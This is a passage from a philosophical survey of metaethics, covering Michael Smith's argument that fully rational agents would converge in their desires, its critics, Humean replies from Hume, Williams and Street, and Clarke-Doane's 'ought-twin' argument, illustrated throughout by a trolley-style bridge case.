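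This is convincing about torture, but the comparison with bats is limited because people learned how bats behave by watching them and could correct predictions that failed, while nobody can watch an ideal observer. Kawall can answer that reliable people have knowledge even if they cannot check how reliable they are. But if an ordinary Clara predicts that the observer would send the old man home, and an ordinary Tomas predicts that it would send him to prison, this answer does not help them find out which of them is reliable.

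## Michael Smith: would fully rational agents come to want the same things?

Nobody can consult an ideal observer, and even people who knew its verdict could ask why a stranger's approval should matter. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith appealed instead to the person who has to act, arguing that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He also argued that moral facts exist only if all fully rational agents would want the same things, and he was optimistic that they would. In 2024 he concluded that his argument for this had failed, and he now makes a case for a more limited agreement on different grounds.

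### What a fully rational self would advise

Moral judgements seem to be beliefs about objective facts, so Clara or Tomas must be mistaken about the push. They also seem to motivate people. If Tomas sincerely thinks pushing is wrong, we expect him to be at least a little reluctant to do it. But Hume held that beliefs can't move people to act unless they also have a desire. These three claims are hard to reconcile, and this is the problem Smith's title refers to.

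Smith's solution relies on two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is the desire and belief that lead someone to act. A normative reason justifies an act, and Smith thought people have one when their fully rational selves would want them to act that way. Suppose Tomas believes that his fully rational self would want him not to push the man. If he felt no reluctance to push, his desires would not fit his belief about what is desirable, and he would be incoherent. So a moral judgement can be a belief and still motivate anyone who is rational.

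Smith treats a person's rational self as an adviser, and what it would want the person to do can differ from what it would do itself. Suppose Tomas wants only as much pleasure and as little pain as possible over his whole life, and an apple would serve this better than the chocolate next to it. His rational self would eat the apple. But the actual Tomas can resist the chocolate only by pinching himself hard. If the pain of the pinch would outweigh the apple's advantage over the chocolate, Smith thinks Tomas's rational self would want him to eat the chocolate.

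*Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) lists the conditions for full rationality that Smith took from Bernard Williams: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. For Smith, deliberating correctly mainly meant making one's desires more unified and coherent by bringing them into reflective equilibrium. This is a procedural account of rationality because it does not require the agent to have any particular ends.

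### Why every possible agent has to agree

To avoid making morality relative, Smith held that every possible agent who reasoned perfectly would have to reach the same desires, whatever they wanted to begin with. He thinks agreement among all actual people would not be enough, because it could be an accident. Suppose everyone who has ever lived wanted only one thing for its own sake, that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree however much they reflected, but other people could have existed who all wanted something else, and the moral facts would then have been different for them.

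David Enoch found this incredible. Dalsotto (2018), in *Moral Objectivity, Convergence, and Desires*, quotes his comparison with an experiment in which each person picks a number between 0 and 1. If they all picked the same number, we would want an explanation. Perhaps human beings like the symmetry of 0.5, or something in their brains draws them to 0.7. But no such explanation would work for all *possible* people, since some of them would have different brains and wouldn't like symmetry.

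Smith's explanation was that there are moral truths that people can discover by thinking, although these truths are far from obvious. As evidence, he pointed out that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once seemed hopeless. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, answers that much of this agreement had other causes. Many of the arguments that won people over contained factual or logical mistakes. Some were made to people who were in no position to object, and others succeeded because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. People who shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary also agreed about a great deal before they began arguing.

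Religious authority produced a lot of agreement too, and Smith shared Parfit's view that belief in God had held back moral reasoning. If it did, he cannot use that agreement as evidence of where reasoning leads. Sobel asks for cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Hubin points out that even many such cases would show only what happens to human beings, who may agree partly because they start with similar desires or like to reach a consensus with their neighbours. This objection seems decisive against any argument from history to a claim about all possible agents.

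### Tastes, ideals and reasons

Smith argued that fully rational agents could have different tastes and still agree about what to do in every set of circumstances, because a person's preferences are part of the circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, other people prefer wine, and neither preference rests on a mistake. But he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar that sells good wine.

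Sobel accepts this for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he borrows from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Tomas's refusal to push the man is presumably also an ideal, since he would not want himself to push even if he lost his objection to it. For Smith's agents to agree about every situation, they would all have to draw the line between tastes and ideals in the same place and share the same ideals.

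If all fully rational agents wanted the same things, they would have to agree about more than morality. A woman might now want to dress stylishly even at times when she no longer cares how she looks, without thinking that other people are irrational or immoral if they don't. She regards her ideal as optional. If all fully rational agents had the same ideals, she would either be wrong to regard it as optional or have to give it up. It is hard to believe that perfect reasoning would change her mind in either way.

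Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. Smith had argued that without convergence, people who disagreed about reasons would be talking about different things, because each would mean "a reason for me". Sobel answers that two people can discuss what a third has reason to do. If Clara and Tomas disagree about whether a friend has a reason to learn the piano, both can be talking about what that friend would want after deliberating well, and one of them can be wrong.

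Smith also argued that a desire someone merely happens to have is arbitrary and so cannot justify anything. But a preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla is arbitrary in this sense and still a good reason to choose chocolate. Sobel rightly finds it absurd to conclude, as Smith's view requires, that nobody would have a reason to choose the flavour they like or even to avoid pain if some possible agent reasoned perfectly and ended up with different desires.

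His objection does less damage to what Smith says about morality. Clara and Tomas want to know whether any bystander may push the man, not only what their own desires support. Sobel grants that the Humean view he defends probably cannot supply reasons that apply to every rational agent. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argues that people can take their moral commitments seriously without expecting all rational agents to share them. That may be true of Tomas, but he would then have to stop claiming that Clara has made a mistake in her reasoning.

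### Agents who start too far apart

Perfect reasoning can bring some people's desires closer together. Hubin imagines two people who want their friends to flourish but do not care about strangers. When they try to make their desires more systematic, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so both come to want everyone to flourish.

But suppose a third person wants other people to suffer and die, and wants this for its own sake. He makes no factual mistakes, and his desires fit together well. Learning more about suffering would only help him cause it. Hubin allows that information can sometimes change an intrinsic desire. A climber who discovers that her hobby terrifies her family may try to lose her love of danger. But she does this because she also cares about her family, and the third person need not care about anyone.

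Deliberation might even increase the differences between what people want. Two voters who want slightly different rates of income tax could each look for the principles behind their preferences, and one might end up wanting a radically equal society while the other wanted almost no taxation. There may also be no single answer to what one person would want if fully rational. Several sets of general desires can fit the particular desires someone starts with, as two principles fitted the judgements about promises that Clara and Tomas shared, and perhaps none of these sets is more unified than all the others.

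Hubin also doubts that unity makes desires any better. Someone who likes strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines could make their tastes more systematic by coming to like all berries and no citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what error this would correct.

Gilbert Harman described a less extreme figure than the lover of suffering, a successful criminal who treats the other members of his organisation decently but has no objection to robbing or injuring outsiders. According to *The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, this criminal has not overlooked any evidence or argument, and he is neither irrational nor weak-willed. If such a person is possible, fully rational agents do not all want to avoid harming strangers, and by Smith's standard there is no moral fact that they should.

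Smith replied that the criminal must be intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his opinion although nearly everyone disagrees. This may be true of many criminals, but *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* rejects it as an answer to Harman. A criminal could listen carefully to his critics, admit that he might be wrong and ask them for an argument. If every argument started from a concern for outsiders that he lacks, he could remain unconvinced without being arrogant.

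### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith now accepts that he never showed what is wrong with such reasoners. In 1994 he expected that as people improved their arguments, their beliefs about what is desirable would converge and their desires would follow. But the conclusions of these arguments are only as good as the judgements people start with, as Kelly and McGrath had pointed out about reflective equilibrium.

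Smith illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at philosophy. Each studies the other's premises, finds reasons to reject them, and makes their own beliefs and desires as coherent as possible. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, and neither regards the other as an equally reliable judge.

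If both are ideal reasoners, ideal reasoners do not converge. Smith therefore needed to show that at least one of them had started from premises that did not deserve belief. The natural way to do this would combine three statements:

1. Something is desirable if all ideal reasoners would want it.
2. Ideal reasoners are people who reason well from credible premises.
3. Credible premises are those from which good reasoning leads to knowledge of what is desirable.

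Nobody can use these statements to decide between Shinger and Shcanlon. To know whose premises are credible, we would have to know what is desirable, and to know that, we would have to know which of the two is an ideal reasoner. In 1994, Smith tried to avoid this circle by excluding people guilty of arrogance or "group-think". He now says he could not explain what either fault was without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

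Clara and Tomas are in the same position. The failure is serious for anyone who thinks, as Smith did, that moral facts require convergence. Smith says it is no surprise that some philosophers took his book to support an error theory, the view that moral judgements presuppose facts that do not exist. He avoids that conclusion by no longer trying to argue from people's existing moral beliefs.

### What makes someone good at being an agent

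For some kinds of things, knowing what the thing is is enough to know what makes a good one. Judith Jarvis Thomson's examples include toasters, which are better if they brown bread without burning it, and burglars, who are better if they do not get caught. Calling someone a good burglar does not express approval of burglary. Smith thinks we can also work out what makes a good agent from what an agent is, and so rank agents from worst to best without making any moral assumptions.

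Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, gives the current version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a being that can find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it.
2. An ideal agent has these abilities to the greatest possible degree, and has them robustly. That is, she would still have them and use them well if things had been somewhat different.
3. Agents exist over time, and what Clara does on Monday can damage her abilities on Friday. She might deceive herself about something she will need to know, or neglect a skill. If she avoids this only because she happens not to want to do it, her abilities on Friday depend on luck. An ideal agent therefore wants, for its own sake, to keep her abilities and not to interfere with her later use of them.
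4. Other people can also deceive Clara or frustrate her plans, and she would never have developed her abilities if nobody had looked after her as a child. To be safe from these dangers too, she must live among ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have such abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
5. Everyone has reason to do what their ideal selves would want them to do. So everyone has reason to help others to have these abilities and not to interfere with them.

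Ideal agents also have enough self-control to do these things when they are tired or tempted not to. Beyond helping and not interfering, people have reason to do whatever they like. Smith counts only the reasons to help and not to interfere as moral, because those reasons apply to people regardless of what they want. Only beings who can think about helping and interfering have these reasons, but the beings they ought to help include babies and many animals.

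This agreement is much narrower than the one Smith hoped for in 1994. Ideal agents can differ about wine, clothes and careers, and he now says he was wrong to demand agreement about reasons of that sort. This removes most of Sobel's objection. Smith can also say what is wrong with Hubin's lover of suffering and Harman's criminal, because both lack desires that every ideal agent has. But he can say this only because he has moved from procedural to substantive rationality. Whether he has assumed his conclusion now depends on whether those desires follow from the idea of an agent.

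Smith thinks his Humean opponents have to accept that fully rational agents would come to want the same things. He accuses them of contradicting themselves. They say that ideal agents can have any intrinsic desires at all, but he argues that ideal agents must be robust and that robust agents must have certain intrinsic desires. A Humean can avoid the contradiction by denying that ideal agents have to be robust in Smith's sense. In his 2024 article, Smith claimed only that his account of ideal agents is better than the Humean one, and he left the argument that it is the best for another occasion.

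### Does a good agent have to last?

Many good things do not keep themselves in working order. Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, gives the example of a missile, which works well by destroying itself. He suspects that Smith requires agents to preserve their abilities because describing agency this way makes it easier to derive moral conclusions.

Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*, defends Smith by distinguishing activities that people can finish from those they cannot. Telling a joke ends with the punch line, but spending time with friends is never complete. A missile needs its ability to find the target only until it hits the target. Lindeman thinks acting on one's deepest desires is more like spending time with friends, because people want such things as knowledge, health and the welfare of their families, which they never finish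 pursuing. An agent would therefore need to keep her abilities for as long as she exists.

This is true of many desires, but some come to an end. Suppose a composer wants above all to finish one symphony. She takes a drug that lets her complete it but leaves her barely able to plan anything afterwards. If we judge her by how well she achieved what she most wanted, she was an excellent agent. Lindeman can reply that an agent's function is to satisfy whatever desires she has throughout her life, and that the composer will have others. But an agent who cared only about the symphony could ask why that is the right description of her function, and Bukoski's suspicion would apply again.

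### Does a good agent need good neighbours?

Smith makes the quality of one agent depend on the quality of others, which is odd, because a good burglar does not have to live among good burglars. His explanation is that Clara's abilities are less secure if her neighbours might turn on her. That gives Clara a reason to want her neighbours to be helpful, but it does not explain why she is a worse agent if she has no wish to help them.

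Smith used to fill this gap by comparing an agent's later self to other people. Clara cannot directly control what Tomas believes and wants, or what she herself will believe and want in ten years. In a 2013 paper that Dalsotto discusses, Smith argued that her relation to her later self is therefore not deeply different from her relation to other people. If an ideal agent looks after her later self, she should look after other people too. Bukoski objected that Smith had not shown why the remaining differences were irrelevant. Clara will one day be her later self but will never be Tomas, and an egoist cares about that difference.

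Lindeman thinks Smith can do without the comparison. Clara's future abilities depend on other people, and she cannot tell whose help she will need. If she cares only about some people, she may harm someone on whom she will later depend. A truly robust agent would be safe even in very unlikely situations, so she would want to help everyone. But in other unlikely situations, the stranger she helps becomes her enemy and uses his new abilities against her. Lindeman mentions this problem and suggests that Smith may be able to reply that Clara has to protect herself only as far as she can. But an agent with that aim might help people selectively and keep some of them weak.

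Smith considers people who protect themselves by power or isolation, but he thinks their safety is fragile because others could become stronger or find them. His ideal agents would be safer, since neighbours who stopped wanting to help would still have the self-control to do it. But this comparison depends on which possibilities we consider. Smith starts from a world where everyone is ideal and imagines small changes to it, so most of Clara's neighbours remain nearly ideal. If we started from the actual world, she might be safer behind a good wall than among people she trusted. Much of the safety that Smith attributes to ideal agents' desires therefore comes from his assumption that they live together.

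Gewirth's proof had a similar gap. Smith's argument has the advantage of not claiming that Clara has a right to anything, but Tomas can still admit that his help would make Clara a more secure agent while denying that withholding it makes him a worse agent.

Bukoski has another objection, which would apply even if all ideal agents did want to help. In 1994 Smith used "ideal" for people whose desires no reasoning could criticise, but he now uses it for outstanding examples of agents. A person could agree that an outstanding agent would want to help strangers and still ask why that agent's desires should give her reasons, just as she could ask why she should care what an outstanding burglar would do. Enoch's shmagent objection raises much the same question. Lindeman replies that a good adviser must not be right merely by luck. An adviser who might deceive herself whenever it suited her would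 learn what is desirable only by luck, so a reliable one must want to protect her ability to learn the truth. This gives an adviser a good reason to protect her own mind, but it is less clear why she must care about the minds of strangers.

### How much does each reason weigh?

If Smith's argument succeeds, Clara and Tomas both have a reason to help the five people on the track, who are about to lose all their abilities, and both have a reason not to interfere with the heavy man. They need to know which reason is stronger, and Smith admits that his argument leaves this vague. He says the best option is the one that balances helping, not interfering and living as one likes most nearly as they would be balanced if everyone were ideal. Nobody has seen such a world, and people could disagree about which option most resembles it.

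What counts as interference is also vague. Agony can stop a person from acting at all, while a very faint pain makes no difference to what anyone does. Pain can increase gradually from one to the other, with no exact point at which causing it becomes interference. What counts as helping is vague in the same way.

Smith thinks further argument could make the reasons more precise. He would let people use their moral judgements as evidence, but only judgements that reflect values such as freedom, equality and respect, which he thinks his argument supports. This would exclude someone who thinks random killing is a duty, but not Shinger or Shcanlon, who both care about these values. Shinger would have to give up pure utilitarianism, because on Smith's theory each person has a special reason not to interfere with others, not merely a reason to reduce the total amount of interference. But Shinger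 could still think this reason is weak while Shcanlon thinks it is strong.

Smith thinks most people recognise both a reason to help and a reason not to interfere in tram cases, and judge that helping matters more in some cases and not interfering in others. The harder variations may have answers that philosophers have not yet found. Or reasoning may be unable to settle them, and people may need a social rule that does not yet exist. Individuals could commit to treating one reason as stronger, and this might be enough for a few friends who knew about each other's commitments. But Smith thinks strangers need public rules with penalties for breaking them.

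If the bridge is one of these cases, neither Clara nor Tomas has to be mistaken about how much the two reasons weigh. One city could forbid bystanders to push and another could permit it, and both laws would be acceptable ways of making the vague reasons precise. Clara and Tomas could then agree on what their own city's law should be only by negotiating or voting. A bystander in a city with no rule would still have to decide within thirty seconds.

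## The Humean reply: reason does not choose our ultimate ends

Followers of David Hume think a person could be fully rational and still want other people to suffer, which Michael Smith hoped to show was impossible. On their view, Clara can use reasoning to work out how fast the tram is moving and whether the heavy man's body would stop it, but not what to care about for its own sake. She and Tomas could therefore disagree about the push forever without either reasoning badly.

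### What reasoning can do to a desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume attacked the old idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person. He recognised two kinds of reasoning: working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and working out causes and effects from experience. A merchant who adds up his accounts wants the total only because he has debts to pay and things to buy. Similarly, nobody cares that one thing causes another if they are indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reasoning can direct a desire but cannot produce one by itself, and therefore cannot resist one either, since that would take an opposing impulse. People who think they are resisting temptation by reason are, in his view, restrained by a calm passion, such as love of life, which they mistake for reason because they hardly feel it.

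Hume also argued that a desire cannot be contrary to reason, because it does not represent anything and so cannot be false. People call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a mistake, as when someone longs for a fruit that tastes foul, or when the person chooses means that will not work. Even then, Hume thought, the fault is in the belief. Where there is no false belief, he saw nothing unreasonable even in preferring "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger, or one's own lesser good to one's greater good. Many modern Humeans do not go this far, and would at least criticise desires that are incoherent.

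Desires probably do represent things, since Clara's wish to save the five is about those five people. But desires don't seem to be true or false as beliefs are. If the five die, Clara's belief that they would live was false, while her desire that they live was merely unsatisfied. Parfit could accept this, because he thinks that the awfulness of agony gives people a reason to want to avoid it, and someone can fail to respond to that reason without having a false desire.

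A later argument of Hume's, from *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), fits the bridge case better. Hume compared moral judgement with geometry. A geometer infers unknown relations in a figure from known ones, but a moral judge has to know all the relevant facts before giving a verdict, such as whether a dead man attacked his killer first. After that, "the understanding has no farther room to operate", and only a feeling of approval or blame can follow. Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father, whereas Nero knew that he was killing his mother, so Nero's failing was not a lack of information.

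A rationalist could answer that reason still has to discover how the act is related to a moral rule. Hume asked what this relation could be. Ingratitude is ill will in return for good, but returning good for ill involves the same contrast, and we often admire it. Hume added that a young tree that outgrows and kills its parent has all the same relations to it that Nero had to his mother. The tree is a weak example, because Nero chose to kill and knew whom he was killing. But a rationalist who adds these facts still has to explain how anyone could infer from them that the killing was wrong.

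Hume also asked what happens when someone keeps demanding reasons. A man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to be healthy because illness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. Grisez and colleagues describe much the same series of questions, but they think reason grasps the goods at the end of it, whereas Hume thought people simply feel drawn to some things and repelled by others. Both sides agree the questions have to stop somewhere, so the series does not show which is right.

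*Hume's Ethics* (2023) points out that none of this made Hume a moral sceptic. He thought people rely heavily on reasoning to find out which acts and institutions are useful, and that a feeling for the happiness of mankind makes them prefer useful acts to harmful ones. But this makes moral agreement depend on human beings sharing that feeling. Reasoners with different feelings could know everything we know and still approve of different things.

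### Williams on whose reasons they are

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. The man wants to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to, because his desire rests on a false belief. For Williams, deliberation includes more than finding means to an end. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to decide what would make it entertaining, and someone who vividly imagines getting what they want may stop wanting it.

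Williams illustrated the opposite view with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams could not see what the family meant by saying that Owen had a reason to join, unless they meant that it would be better if he did. He later made the same argument about a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. We can call the man selfish or brutal, but if none of his own motives could lead him to treat her better, Williams thought he has no reason to.

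Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Williams's requirement does not limit what deliberation can achieve. If reasoning alone could move anyone to respect other people, everyone would have a reason to respect them, and the requirement would be met in every case. Smith accepted a similar requirement but hoped that all fully rational agents would end up wanting the same things. To reach Hume's conclusion, a Humean has to show that what people want after deliberating rationally depends on what they wanted beforehand.

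### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

The philosopher Sharon Street defends a view she calls Humean constructivism. According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a commentary on one of her articles, she holds that something is a reason for Clara to act if Clara's judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of Clara's other judgements about reasons. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, stresses that these judgements must be Clara's own, and that she can test any of them against the rest.

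People can still be wrong about their reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts Street's example of someone who judges that she must get to Rome at once but does not realise she would have to fly. By her own standards she has a reason to fly, even if she thinks she has none. If she knew that flying was the only way and still denied having any reason to fly, Street would say she had not really judged that she must go.

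These rules concern consistency and means, so they do not determine what anyone should value. Allan Gibbard and others have imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who enjoys torturing people and values it above everything else. He has no false beliefs, sees every consequence of his values, and would keep them however long he reflected. Kantians deny that he is possible, because they think that valuing anything would commit him to valuing humanity. Realists and Street both think he is possible, but realists think his values are wrong, while Street thinks he has a reason to torture people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took this as evidence against views like hers, since torturing people for fun seems wrong whatever the torturer values.

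Street replies that hardly any human could meet these conditions. The actual Caligula presumably wanted to stay alive and to have some people's affection, so his cruelty probably conflicted with other things he valued. An agent with no such conflicts would be more like an alien than a human tyrant, and Street thinks that if we imagined him in full detail, it would seem less strange that his reasons differ from ours. She adds that his reasons are not ours; Tomas can condemn him and has every reason, given his own values, to stop him by force.

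The point about stopping him is convincing, since people can protect a child from a tiger without showing that the tiger has made a mistake. But Dworkin was complaining about Caligula's reasons, not ours. On Street's view, a victim who told Caligula he had no reason to hurt her would be saying something false. It is reassuring that no human being is like this, but an ideal reasoner need not be human. Street has a good answer to anyone who thinks Caligula's wickedness must involve a logical error, because nobody has found one, but her answer to the victim is less satisfying.

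Her theory also has trouble explaining what makes one judgement follow from another. If Clara's own opinion determined what follows from her judgements, she could never be wrong about it, but if something independent of her determined it, at least some standards would not depend on what she values. Sankaran proposes that the content of her judgements depends on the practices of her community, whose members hold one another to what they have said. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, similarly compares moral values to money, which exists because people accept it and which no individual can abolish by refusing to believe in it. This makes morality firmer than one person's opinion, but a community of people with Caligula's values could presumably have a firm morality too.

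Constructivism may give people too few reasons as well as some terrible ones. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone at a café who judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. Street would say that such plainly conflicting thoughts are not real judgements, so they do not create reasons. But the woman is hungry and both dishes are nourishing, so it is odd to say that she has no reason to eat either. Street could appeal to her earlier judgement that she ought to have lunch, since soup would be enough for that. But if people had a reason to do whatever is enough to achieve an end, then people who want to end their hunger would have a reason to kill themselves. A simpler explanation is that nourishing food gives a hungry person a reason to eat it whatever she judges, just as Parfit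 thought that pain gives people a reason to avoid it whatever they judge.

### Agony on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slightly sore arm on Monday or Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be his, that it will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will hate it when it comes. Parfit thought this man was irrational, and most people would agree. Yet the man has made no mistake of fact, and his desires are consistent at the moment he chooses.

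Street answered in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she pointed out that if the man starts to care at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. The earlier selves plot to make the Tuesday self suffer if this is necessary to spare themselves.

Suppose the man needs an operation, which is scheduled for Wednesday. His surgeon has an anaesthetic that leaves only a little pain, but it is not available on Tuesdays. On Monday the man pays £10 to have the operation on Tuesday instead. Early on Tuesday, horrified, he pays another £10 to move it back to Wednesday, and on Wednesday he pays to put it off until the following Tuesday. He could go on like this for years without having the operation. If he looked ahead, he might refuse to pay for the first change, but what he wanted on Monday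 would still be the opposite of what he wanted on Tuesday.

This lets Humeans explain why the man seems irrational, since he keeps undoing his own plans. But each of his selves has consistent desires when it acts. A Humean who says that the man's Monday self must take account of what his Tuesday self will want has added a requirement about what to care about, much as Smith did. Parfit could also object that this explanation misses the main thing wrong with choosing an operation without anaesthetic, which is that it will be agony. The conflict between the man's selves is a result of that.

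Alternatively, the man might stay indifferent when Tuesday comes, noticing the sensation but not minding it. But agony is so bad partly because people hate it while they are having it, so it is not clear that he would be in agony. His indifference on Monday would then be sensible. He seems less irrational the more coherent we make him, which helps Street's general case that coherent eccentrics are strange but not mistaken, although he is no longer the man Parfit described.

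Parfit's original example still seems to show that being rational takes more than being consistent. It helps Tomas less, because someone could accept that everyone has a reason to avoid their own future agony but deny that everyone has a reason to prevent other people's. Caligula, for example, could care about his own future agony whatever day it falls on, without caring about anyone else's.

### Has anyone won the moral lottery?

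Street also argues against realists who say that Caligula's values are false. There are countless coherent sets of values. Besides Caligula's, she mentions those of people who care most about counting blades of grass or clasping their hands. Evolution and upbringing gave us our values, and different causes could have given us others. A realist thinks that one of these sets, or a few, are correct, and that ours is close to being one of them. When asked why ours would be close, the realist can only repeat that our values are correct. Street compares the realist to someone who insists that she has won the New York Lottery when her only evidence is that she bought a ticket.

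The philosopher Richard Chappell answers that the lottery comparison depends on the odds. We know from how a lottery works that every ticket has the same tiny chance. But no random process picked out the moral truth, and nothing requires us to treat every set of values as equally likely to be correct. Chappell thinks it far more likely that pain is bad in itself than that it is good in itself, and it is coherent to start from that view. Street cannot easily reply that people ought to assign equal odds whatever they happen to think, because that would rely on the kind of independent standard she rejects.

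Chappell accepts that on his view we are lucky to think as we do, but he distinguishes a lucky guess from the luck of having acquired a reliable way of thinking. Someone who narrowly escaped growing up in a cult was lucky, but that gives her no reason to doubt what she believes now. Parfit made a related point using the example of a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about what time it is. Nobody could meet this demand, but the clock might still be right.

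These replies show that a realist can be consistent, but not that the realist is in a better position than Caligula, who could also assign high odds to his own values being correct and consider himself lucky. Enoch and McPherson are realists themselves, but in *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?* (2016) they say that a realist has to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truth. Without an explanation, they think it would be more reasonable to doubt that the beliefs match the truth than to attribute the match to luck.

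Chappell's answer is also more persuasive about grass-counting than about the bridge. Nearly everyone doubts that counting grass is what matters most. But Clara thinks that saving more lives probably justifies the push, Tomas thinks that it probably does not, and the point about lotteries does not favour either view.

### Ought and ought-twin

Suppose that realists could answer all these objections, and that Clara and Tomas learned the moral truth. Clarke-Doane argues that they might still not know what to do. In his 2026 comments on *Good as Usual*, he accepts Williamson's claim that there are mind-independent moral truths and that people know many of them. He then asks what such knowledge is for. Applied to the bridge, his argument goes like this:

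1. Clara ought to push the man and save the five. She and Tomas both know this.
2. There is another property, ought-twin, which people could use in much the way we use "ought", to guide, praise and criticise one another. It applies to different acts, and Clara ought-twin *not* to push.
3. Clara and Tomas know this too.
4. They ought to do what they ought to do. But they also ought-twin to do what they ought-twin to do.
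5. So nothing they know settles whether to push.

The earlier suggestion was that rival moralities might be like rival geometries, with Clara and Tomas using "permissible" for different properties. Here, by contrast, they can mean the same thing by "ought" and agree about everything it applies to. A perfect theory of what the word means would not help them, because they are not trying to decide how to use a word. The same problem arises for "rational", "good" and "what there is most reason to do", since each has a twin. Clarke-Doane thinks that Clara could reflect calmly on everything she knows and still have to decide, and not because she lacks motivation or is weak-willed.

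The obvious reply is that "ought" is special and its twin is a philosopher's invention. Enoch and McPherson try to explain what makes "ought" special. They imagine a community whose members follow "schmeasons" instead of reasons and criticise one another for ignoring them. In one version, these people think it obvious that if an act would cause them pain, that counts in favour of doing it. They meet their own standards and would criticise us for failing to meet them. Enoch and McPherson answer that only reasons belong to the normative structure of reality. They compare the other community to people who think in terms of "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise.

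Clarke-Doane asks whether the claim that one property fits reality better than another is itself normative. If it is not, it does not settle what to do, just as a community would not have better taste because its word "tasty" marked a deeper division in nature. If it is, then ought-twin fits reality-twin, and Clara has to choose again. The comparison with grue also seems to favour him. People who expected emeralds to stay grue would wrongly expect to find blue ones after the date, whereas someone who followed ought-twin all her life might never make a false prediction.

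Sepielli, in *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*, doubts that there can be a true rival. If "reason" and "schmeason" have no built-in descriptive content and guide action in the same way, we would have to think about pain, freedom and fairness to find out what there is schmeason to do, just as we do for reason. We would reach the same answers, so the two could not conflict, and a community that thought there was schmeason to cause itself pain would just be wrong. If only "schmeason" has built-in descriptive content, Sepielli thinks that reasons have more authority. This is a good reply to the idea that anyone can make up a rival to morality by listing different acts. But Clara and Tomas already share the concept of a reason and have thought about pain, freedom and fairness as carefully as anyone could, so the reply does not resolve their disagreement.

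Another reply is that the question is confused. Perhaps deciding whether to push just is deciding whether one ought to push, so that anyone who knows the answer to one question knows the answer to the other. Clarke-Doane asks what it means to say that knowledge of what one ought to do "settles" what to do. If the claim states a fact about how that knowledge is related to action, there is a rival relation, settling-twin, and the question of what to do arises again. If the claim expresses a commitment to act, then the commitment settles what to do, rather than the moral fact.

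Sarah McGrath argued in 2025 that some facts clearly settle a kind of practical question. Someone who knows that it will rain has no further question about whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane answers that we cannot derive what we ought to expect from what will happen, any more than we can derive an "ought" from an "is". McGrath seems right about the rain, but that is because believing that it will rain is the same as expecting rain. Believing that one ought to push a man off a bridge is not obviously the same as intending to push him.

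McGrath also suggested that people decide what to do by thinking about the underlying reasons, and that a moral theory then explains why those are the things to do, much as a linguist writes down the rules of a grammar that people already follow. Clarke-Doane partly agrees. He says that to decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child will die without help and that we can give it, but not that helping would be good. So even if "ought" had no possible rival, people could still ask whether to pay attention to it. But he thinks moral theory would then have no more to do with deciding how to act than psychology has.

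### Moral judgements as plans

Clarke-Doane thinks only one kind of theory avoids the problem. This kind of theory treats the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do, which one answers by making a decision rather than discovering a fact. Gibbard developed the best-known version in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). On Gibbard's view, when Tomas judges that he ought not to push the man, he is planning not to push rather than describing the push.

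If this is right, Tomas cannot work out what he ought to do and then wonder whether to do that or what he ought-twin to do. When he concludes that he ought not to push, he has already decided not to. He could describe the property of being what one ought-twin to do, but only as a fact about acts, like cost or popularity, and he would still need a plan for what to do about it.

People make moral judgements about situations they will never be in, so Gibbard's plans have to cover these too. Tomas can plan for the case in which he is Clara, in her situation. Clara's judgement that a bystander may push is a plan that leaves pushing open, while Tomas's plan rules it out. The two plans conflict without any factual disagreement. Gibbard could also explain why moral arguments can be valid. He imagined someone with an opinion about every fact and a plan for every possible situation. An argument is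 valid if any such person who accepted its premises would have to accept its conclusion.

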